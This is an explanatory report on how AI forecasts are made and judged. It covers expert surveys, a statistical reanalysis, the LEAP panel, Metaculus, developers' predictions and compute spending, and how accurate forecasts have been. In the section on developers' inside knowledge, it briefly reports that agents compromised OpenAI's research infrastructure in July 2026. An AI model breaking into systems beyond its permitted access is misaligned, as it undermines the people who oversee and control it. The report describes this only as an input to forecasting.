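The survey also contains a simple trend extrapolation. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. At the same average rate, the median field would reach that level in 19 years, or about 2042, which is close to the HLMI date and 74 years before the date for full automation. The closeness of the first two dates is some reason to take the HLMI answer more seriously, although the same people supplied both figures and human-level performance in one field is a much lower standard than HLMI.

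Changes between surveys are more informative than any single date, because the wording has stayed almost the same and any bias it introduces should be roughly constant. Both dates have moved earlier in each survey since 2022, so researchers have clearly come to expect advanced AI sooner, but it is less clear why. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Near dates have less room to move earlier than distant ones, but the pattern still suggests that researchers changed their general impression of AI more than their view of what it would soon be able to do.

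Asking only for dates can also hide what people think has to happen first. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 66% of respondents said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, but 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% gave both answers. Most of them may expect the breakthrough soon, but they and the people who think current methods are enough base their forecasts on different ideas of AI progress.

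### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Survey answers need a lot of processing before they yield a forecast date. Tom Adamczewski tested which steps affect that date by starting from the same 2023 answers and changing the method one step at a time.

Adamczewski first replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three of a respondent's points. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot do this, and it sometimes misses badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years after the survey, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski also tried other standard families of curves and another way of measuring the errors. None of these changes made much difference to the combined result, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

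Next, Adamczewski took the median of everyone's probabilities for each year instead of the mean. The two can differ widely when opinion is divided. If five people put the chance of full automation by 2080 at 0%, 0%, 5%, 90% and 100%, the mean is 39% and the median is 5%. He found a similar split in the actual answers for 2080 and 2100, with a large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so few respondents held a view close to the mean. The median usually started below the mean and later overtook it, which produced a narrower range of dates. He also considered averaging odds instead of probabilities, which gives extreme answers more influence, but the method broke down because so many answers were at or near 0% or 100%.

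Finally, he merged the answers about tasks with the answers about occupations, giving each question equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 for full automation, where Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

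The new 50% date is 26 years later than the HLMI headline. Almost all of that difference comes from merging the questions, because his other changes barely moved the 50% date for either one. The switch from mean to median affects the later dates. The merged 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the 80% date for either question in the original analysis. A mean can't reach 80% until many of the sceptics' curves rise, and some of those stay near zero for centuries. A median isn't affected by how far below it those curves are.

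Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean and moderate confidence in merging the questions, and he does not present 2073 as the right answer. He is much surer that any summary should show how widely experts disagree. The middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

His case for merging is partly practical. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. Since most readers will remember a single figure, he would prefer one that reflects both questions. He also notes that AI Impacts already merges the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which differ a great deal too.

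The argument for combining the two questions works if they describe the same event, because the gap then comes from the wording, and using both wordings is fairer than choosing one. But if respondents understood them as different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either. We can't tell from the survey which is true. Either way, the 69-year gap is one of the survey's most informative findings, and a reader who sees only 2073 or only 2047 would miss it.

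### A panel that keeps answering

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose experts gave the 2050 date for AGI, asks the same people new questions every month, whereas AI Impacts invites a new set of researchers for each survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's aim as mapping what experts and the public believe about AI, and why. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry. LEAP also puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have proven records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and to members of the public.

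Because the panel stays largely the same, the organisers can see whether individuals have changed their minds. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Of all participants, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. A survey with a new sample each time could have detected the small average rise but not these individual changes.

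Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on AGI. Both gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise it before 2100, and the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median date for an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on METR's eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of LEAP's forecasts, and that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

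The experts' 25th and 75th percentiles for AGI, 2039 and 2065, describe how uncertain the typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree with one another. The figures would be the same if every expert gave exactly those dates, or if a third of them expected AGI around 2030 and another third around 2090. The impact question shows the disagreement better. In 2026, 53% of the experts who had answered both times thought level 8 the most likely, and the rest chose other levels. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, and their answers ranged from 7 years away at the 15th percentile to 50 years away at the 85th.

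LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote in the institute's article describes it as beating the top human performance, which is a harder test. The forecast is also about what the panel will agree on, so a panelist has to predict both the technology and the other panelists' opinions.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute made a mistake in reporting LEAP's first wave because one question asked panelists to predict future opinion. Panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the "rapid" scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or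 weeks. The "moderate" scenario lies in between. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the experts had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

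Two imaginary panelists make the problem clearer. One is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will nonetheless call it rapid. This panelist answers 23% and thinks there is no chance that rapid will be the most popular choice. The other sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. The share this panelist expects on average is:

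0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%

Both panelists give the same answer, although one puts the chance of rapid progress at zero and the other at 23%. The second could also reasonably have answered 0%, since that is the single most likely share. Nobody can infer these probabilities from the answers, because the survey didn't collect them.

The correction took a few weeks. A reader complained that the published summary left out the words "best matching". One of the report's authors agreed to add them but defended the use of probabilities, arguing that a group's later judgement can legitimately settle a question with no objective answer. Such a judgement can settle which scenario came about, but it does not turn a predicted share of votes into a probability. The reader then explained this difference, and titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 timelines model, helped to persuade the institute. By early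 December, it had changed both the report and its announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

The reader also objected that the slow scenario already involves a great deal of progress. A panelist who expects AI to stall therefore has no suitable option, and the label "slow" may make that much progress seem like the minimum. The author replied that the slow scenario would still be the closest match for a stalled world, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. This clarifies which option to choose, but a vote for "slow" could still come from someone who expects no progress at all or from someone who expects a good deal. LEAP's later AGI question avoids the problem with vote shares because panelists give the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

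### What Metaculus adds

On Metaculus, anyone can make a forecast and change it at any time, and the site scores forecasters once the answer is known. The combined forecast can therefore change within days of news. Its median date for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues, and had risen to 2033 by February 2026. The AI Impacts surveys could easily miss such a reversal because of the long gaps between them.

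Metaculus also has to state in advance how its question will be settled. A single AI system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it as an AI, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, score highly across many academic subjects and solve interview-level programming problems. AI Impacts has no such test for HLMI, and LEAP has its panel decide the outcome.

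When a forecasting question requires AI to pass every part of a definite test, the forecast date depends on the hardest part. A forecaster who expects AI to do all office work by 2030, but does not expect robots with good hands until 2040, should answer 2040. A later Metaculus date could therefore mean that the crowd has become more pessimistic about robots but has not changed its mind about software.

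The Metaculus date also comes from whoever chooses to take part, so it is hard to say whose opinion it represents. AI Impacts knows whom it invited, so it can compare the people who replied with those who did not. The Metaculus median of 2033 matches the median from a survey, conducted the same month, of 59 leaders and researchers concerned with AI safety and other existential risks. It is nine years earlier than the date from AI Impacts' much larger sample of published researchers. Different definitions and the 14 months between the surveys explain some of that gap. The rest may reflect who answered, but the published medians do not show how much of the gap is due to this.

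## What does a developer's stated plan tell a forecaster?

Most people who answer surveys about AI see a new model when the public does. Developers see it months earlier and decide how much to spend on the next one. They also have products to sell and money to raise. How much a forecaster can learn from a developer's plan depends on the kind of plan.

### The price of being wrong

News reports tend to describe four different things as a company's plans: a leader's prediction of what AI will be able to do, a research target with a date, signed contracts for chips and computing power, and the construction of a data centre. A mistake can cost very little or a fortune, depending on the kind of plan. In the largest example here, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, in a November filing for its stock-market listing, according to Observer's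 *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

| Kind of plan | Example | What would prove it wrong | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027 | AI still lacks the ability | Some credibility |
| Dated research target | OpenAI's automated AI researcher by March 2028 | The company misses its own goal | Some credibility, though it usually marks its own work |
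| Spending commitment | Anthropic's $900.9 billion | Too few customers for the computing power | Payments it still has to make |
| Construction | A half-built data centre | Too few customers for the building | Money already spent, less whatever another use brings in |

Mistakes cost more further down the table, but the forecast also becomes vaguer. A prediction can be about a precise level of ability, while a data centre implies only that somebody will want a lot of computing.

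### Anthropic's forecast to the White House

In March 2025 Anthropic answered a request from the White House's science and technology office for advice on a national AI plan. It defined powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in all the ways a person can, and work alone on tasks for days or weeks.

The strength of the forecast depends on the document. In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its web announcement of the submission, Anthropic wrote "we expect" them in late 2026 or early 2027, and attributed this to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. "Could" is compatible with a probability of 20%, and "expect" normally means more than 50%. The government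 received the weaker wording, and the stronger one became better known. (The submission was firmer about a later date. It stated that powerful AI would arrive during the current administration, which ends in January 2029.)

*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made Anthropic's forecast testable. Redwood inferred that powerful AI should be able to do essentially all AI research and development without human help. It should also be able to take over the remote scientific work of almost any single company or laboratory, and most remote white-collar jobs. The forecast fails if AI obviously cannot do any of this by the start of July 2027. Redwood assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%.

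Redwood worked backwards to earlier milestones because waiting until July 2027 would leave little time to act if the forecast were right. It compressed the AI 2027 scenario's timeline to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI arrives in March 2027, and compared the result with its own expectations.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Length of company engineering task that AI usually completes |
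|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |
| December 2026, Redwood's own expectation | 1.75 times | Nearly one day |

Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because the compressed timeline required much faster progress than the trends implied. METR's trend at the time implied an 80% time horizon of about three hours by the end of 2026, far short of automating all research engineering. Redwood didn't expect AI's help with research to close the gap, because it estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. Even after AI had taken over engineering, powerful AI might be another one to four years away. Redwood thought that reaching it by early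 2027 would probably require a kind of breakthrough that happens about once a decade.

AI progress in 2026 was faster than the trend Redwood relied on. The 80% time horizon reached three hours with the Mythos preview in April, about eight months early. Work inside AI companies, however, looks much closer to Redwood's expectation than to the compressed timeline. Under that timeline, AI would usually complete tasks of many months by September, but in October OpenAI's agents still could not finish most four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided. The evidence on engineers' speed is harder to interpret. The fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported would roughly fit the compressed timeline, while Kokotajlo's lower estimate is closer to Redwood's.

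Anthropic's own assessment counts most. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not seem close to replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. With seven months to go, the forecast will come true only if there is a very large jump in capability.

If the prediction fails, that alone will be weak evidence about who was the better forecaster. The chance of failure was 94% by Redwood's own estimate and 50% by the one it assigned to Anthropic, so a failure would favour Redwood by a little less than two to one. A success would favour Anthropic by more than eight to one. This is a good reason to ask companies for predictions about the next six months as well as the next two years.

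Amodei made one such prediction in March 2025, when he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported in September 2026, a year after that period ended, that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Redwood considers the share of code a poor measure. In 2025 Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20–40%, although AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

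### How OpenAI's intern passed

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called these internal goals at the time, and Redwood Research quotes him as adding that OpenAI "absolutely may be quite wrong" about the dates. The dates are therefore targets, and anyone who enters March 2028 in a table of predictions is treating a target as a forecast.

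In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the intern goal, "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much direction the system can receive.

The measurements came from an AI classifier, which judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. OpenAI counted only the tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the latest six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

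An AI intern can reasonably need help, since human interns do too and OpenAI had specified human direction. But a forecaster who had pictured an AI that could work alone for three days would have marked the goal as missed. OpenAI wrote the definition, collected the data and announced the result, so it is easier to forecast whether OpenAI will say it met its goal than whether an outside judge will agree.

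The 2028 goal is similarly vague. OpenAI describes an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. Supervision could mean approving a research programme once a month or stepping in twice a day when the system gets stuck. A forecaster who wants to use the date should write down now a test for whether the goal has been met.

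For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months. On two separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its headcount. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). These choices are hypothetical, but unlike the word "intern", they show how much the researchers value the agents.

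Research ideas still came mostly from people. The researchers responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, and one of them credited it with key insights. If the 2028 system has to choose its own research directions, this change is the most relevant one for a forecaster to track, but two months is too short a period to extrapolate from.

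### What a trillion-dollar budget predicts

A company that signs a ten-year contract for computing power is implicitly forecasting that it will have a use for that power. A reader can roughly work out Anthropic's forecast from its figures.

Observer reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports $16.3 billion for the first half. That leaves about $17 billion for the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at the same pace. Of the company's $900.9 billion in commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than that annual rate. Anthropic also expected to receive $84.6 billion from its listing and a private share sale, so it could pay the commitments due that year without any revenue growth.

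The larger payments come later. Mint reports that about half of the total is due through 2030, which works out to roughly $120 billion a year after September 2027, about 1.8 times current annual sales. Anthropic also has to pay salaries and other costs, so suppose its revenue has to triple. Tripling would be hard for an ordinary company, but Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter was about 12 times its level a year earlier.

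The contracts imply confidence in fairly ordinary business growth, and wider use of existing AI might be enough to justify them. A company could have signed them whether it expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" (Anthropic's phrase for powerful AI) in 2027 or a decade of good sales of coding assistants. The $900.9 billion therefore doesn't by itself show a bet on early AGI.

Some of the money is also more firmly committed than the rest. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, and that cancelable or planned contracts could nearly double the total. Anthropic owes the firm payments however its business performs. A cancelable contract is closer to an option, so the company loses much less money if its plans turn out to be wrong.

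### From an announcement to a training run

Forecasters who model computing power, or compute, use these plans more directly. They convert money or electricity into chips, and chips into the number of calculations available for training:

training compute = chips × calculations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

In its 2025 submission, Anthropic projected that training a single leading model would require about five gigawatts of power by 2027. A forecaster can use this figure to estimate training compute. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws two kilowatts, five gigawatts would run 2.5 million chips. If each chip can do 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second and achieves 40% of that for 100 days, the training run would use about 1.7 × 10²⁸ calculations. The forecaster then needs a separate trend to estimate the model's abilities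 from its training compute.

This treats the five gigawatts as if they will exist. A more careful forecaster multiplies each planned site by the chance that it will be running on time:

expected capacity = sum of (planned capacity × probability of opening by the date)

For example, a developer might plan ten gigawatts of capacity, with three under construction and seven only announced. If the first group has a 90% chance of opening on time and the second has a 30% chance, the expected capacity is 2.7 + 2.1 = 4.8 gigawatts, less than half the planned total. These percentages are illustrative. A forecaster has to estimate real ones by comparing promised opening dates with evidence from satellite images, building permits and power connections at each site. A request for a grid connection is weaker evidence than a finished connection, because a developer can apply in several places and build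 in only one.

Forecasters cannot calculate a completion rate from projects that are not yet due, and about half of Anthropic's commitments fall after 2030. Its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, provides an earlier test. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic expected to have all the capacity by December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on. Anthropic pays different fees while the capacity is still arriving, so a long delay should eventually show up in its accounts.

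Even a poor completion rate may move the forecast date less than one would expect. If training compute would otherwise quadruple every year, it would double every six months, so having only half the planned capacity delays any given level by six months. Delays that recur every year matter more because they slow the growth rate. A hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years if compute quadruples annually and 4.2 years if it triples. Data centres also compete for the same chips and electrical equipment, so they are likely to be late together. A forecast that treats delays at each site as independent will have too narrow a range.

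### Inside knowledge and the sales pitch

Developers know things that outsiders don't. For METR's November assessment of the company, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of how its models were progressing, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zinner reports that the material Anthropic then redacted included forecasts for future models. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey had no comparable information.

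Developers also put money behind their plans. Sarma and colleagues include capital investment among the inputs with predictive value, because it reflects informed bets by people who would lose money if they were wrong.

Developers can also slow progress toward their own goals. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In August it restricted its Astra model because of possible hacking abilities. Many published forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so they leave out decisions like these.

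However, each of these companies has an audience to persuade. Anthropic planned to raise up to $90.4 billion in total from its listing and private share sale, and investors were paying partly for rapid progress. In the 2025 submission to the government in which it forecast powerful AI, Anthropic also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, which would help make the forecast come true. Anthropic may have been sincere, but the forecast would have been useful to the company whether or not it was well founded.

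Rivalry also weakens a developer's plan as evidence of what it expects. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making AI that builds better AI the core of the business plan, with the company losing to competitors if it fails. A company in that position may spend heavily on an outcome it considers unlikely. If success is worth ten times the investment, the investment is profitable on average at any probability above 10%. So the spending implies that the company's leaders don't dismiss the outcome, but not that they expect it.

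The hardest objection to answer is circularity. Sarma and colleagues, who count investment as a signal, also warn that forecasts shape what they predict. A company's leader predicts powerful AI, which helps the company raise money, and the company spends it on data centres. Observers then take the data centres as confirmation that powerful AI is near.

The error is one of double counting. Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 20% chance, which is odds of one to four. A developer's chief executive then predicts it, and the forecaster considers that prediction twice as likely if the milestone really is near. The company goes on to spend $100 billion because of the prediction, as it would have done whether or not the prediction was right:

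new odds = 1/4 × 2 (the prediction) × 1 (the spending, given the prediction) = 1/2

That is a probability of 33%. Someone who treats the spending as fresh evidence, worth another factor of two, arrives at 50%.

Outside investment would be independent evidence for a developer's forecast if the investors had reached their own view of the technology. Some probably have, but many of the largest also do business with the developer. Hürriyet Daily News points out that Google and Amazon are each shareholders, suppliers and resellers of Anthropic. Observer lists Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft as partners in the $26 billion private sale. A supplier can profit from its customer's orders even if the customer's forecast is wrong.

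Still, the spending buys computing power, which may bring the milestone closer. A forecaster should therefore include the spending in the compute projection as a cause of progress, and not count it again as testimony from the developer.

The same spending makes a change of plan more expensive. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry must improve AI more slowly, but Anthropic's payments will fall due at the same rate even if it does. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that computing power freed by a safety rule mostly moves to other models. In the week after the new restrictions, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and the allocation to other models rose by enough to offset about 85% of the fall.

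### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's November filings show how far a company's expectations can exceed what it has measured. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Anthropic meets it when models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain, and the acceleration looks likely to increase if the trend continues. The policy applies if the company either observes such a doubling or expects one.

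Zinner compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it added that it might meet the threshold imminently. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It explained that this judgement came from its expectations for later models and its general pace of progress, not from observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had stated in its documentation for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

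These statements are consistent because one is about a released model and the other is about where the company thinks its research is going. The measurements were already close to the threshold. METR's own estimate was a factor of 1.9, and it calculated 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

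Anthropic has a good reason to act on expectations. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show a faster trend, the research behind it is months old. A safety rule that required proof would therefore always take effect late. The company admitted in the November filings that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it happened. The announcement also creates work for Anthropic, because the policy ties requirements to the threshold, including records of critical development activity and closer monitoring of staff and AI systems.

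Anthropic's announcement on 10 November gave forecasters a prediction from people with excellent information, but no new measurement, and Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it. Anyone who treats the announcement as a second data point alongside METR's estimate of 1.9 is probably counting much of the same evidence twice, because METR's estimate came from Anthropic's data. Forecasters also cannot score the prediction later, because Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

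## Which inputs have been most accurate so far?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but many shorter-range forecasts from 2024 and 2025 can now be checked. Experts and superforecasters mostly underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Extrapolating trends from the last few years of data worked well, but extrapolating from data going back to 2019 predicted slower progress than occurred.

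### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares what superforecasters, the general public, AI experts, company leaders and Todd himself expected with what happened up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Some of the forecasts come from LEAP, the standing panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

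| Question | What others expected | What Todd expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly less than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Well below Todd on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | About 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier AI | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |
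| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | Not given | 5.7% |

FrontierMath contains extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains competitive programming problems. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. He thinks he may have been too optimistic on only one question, revenue.

The order of the groups' forecasts varies by question. When LEAP asked about the 80% time horizon in April and May 2026, superforecasters gave the highest median for the end of the year, at 3.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the public's was 3 hours. METR published its result of 3 hours 6 minutes for the Mythos preview three days before the survey closed.

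A rough calculation suggests where those answers came from. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, with 8.4 months of the year left. METR's doubling times since 2019 and since 2023 give:

1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 6.5) = 3.7 hours

1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 4.3) = 5.8 hours

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were close to the older, slower trend, while Todd's were close to the newer one. A year earlier, he had made the same mistake as the others. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two trends.

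Todd also thinks he misread benchmark scores. Near the bottom of the scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to extrapolate the odds of a correct answer (the score divided by its distance from 100%). In 2025, the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 41%, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Another nine months at that rate would give a score of about 90%, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score to 24% at the end of 2024. Starting from o3, the odds only doubled in 2025, and the same method gives about 55%. A forecaster could have got almost any answer between 55% and 90% by choosing a different starting point.

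Forecasts for 2025 alone were much more accurate than Todd's results would suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. The median was too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability (62% against 82%), and on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% against 72.6%). It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, for which Lifland and Kokotajlo report a forecast of 88% and a score of 81%. They also report that the respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

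Forecasters did best on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. People in the AI industry tend to predict both that AI will improve very fast and that it will transform the world. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that only the first prediction has come true so far. The lack of a large economic effect doesn't show who is right about the next few years, because someone expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027 and someone expecting decades of gradual adoption could both have forecast an ordinary 2026.

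### Company leaders and their deadlines

Todd finds that company leaders' predictions for the next six months would have been pretty accurate if allowed six to 18 months to come true. For example, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, and Anthropic reported reaching that share in its own code about a year late.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) uses a stricter standard and counts Amodei's prediction as a miss. It lists 11 prominent public predictions, five of which had settled by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 had come true on time. The four misses also include Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

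The two scorers are answering different questions. Anyone who signed a contract that depended on Amodei's date would have lost money, but his prediction was still a better guide to whether AI would soon write most code than predictions that this was decades away. However, the Ledger is designed to collect the most prominent predictions, and five of those are too few to give a reliable success rate for company leaders.

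Success rates also depend on how bold the predictions are. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. More cautious predictions could have had a higher success rate, but they would have been less informative.

Todd's rule implies that the real wait is one to three times as long as company leaders expect. Applying it to Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 gives a range from early 2027 to early 2031. This range is only a rough guide, because the rule is about six-month predictions, while Anthropic's forecast was for about two years ahead and concerned a much harder milestone.

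### The Millennium Prize Problems

The largest recorded error was in a forecast about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

AI solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in autumn 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean,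 a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #196*).

The first solution took 21 months, while the median answer was about 29 years, which was too long by a factor of about 17. By Todd's rule, company leaders were wrong by a factor of three at most. The researchers' answer also seemed inconsistent with their 2042 date for HLMI, since machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do this one. Anyone could have noticed in advance that at least one of the two dates was probably wrong.

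LEAP's experts did better on an easier question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report wide disagreement, with a quarter of the experts putting the chance at about 81% and another quarter at 30%.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade such probabilities. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better:

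(0.81 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16, (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the median expert did respectably. But the score doesn't reflect how early the event came. Spreading the median expert's 60% evenly over the years to 2040 gives about a 4% chance each year, and only about a 5% chance of a solution by September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about benchmarks, gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

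Todd explains that he had expected having new ideas to be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath. The gap was smaller than he thought, so he was wrong about how the abilities are related as well as how fast they would grow. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

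### How fast events have followed AI 2027

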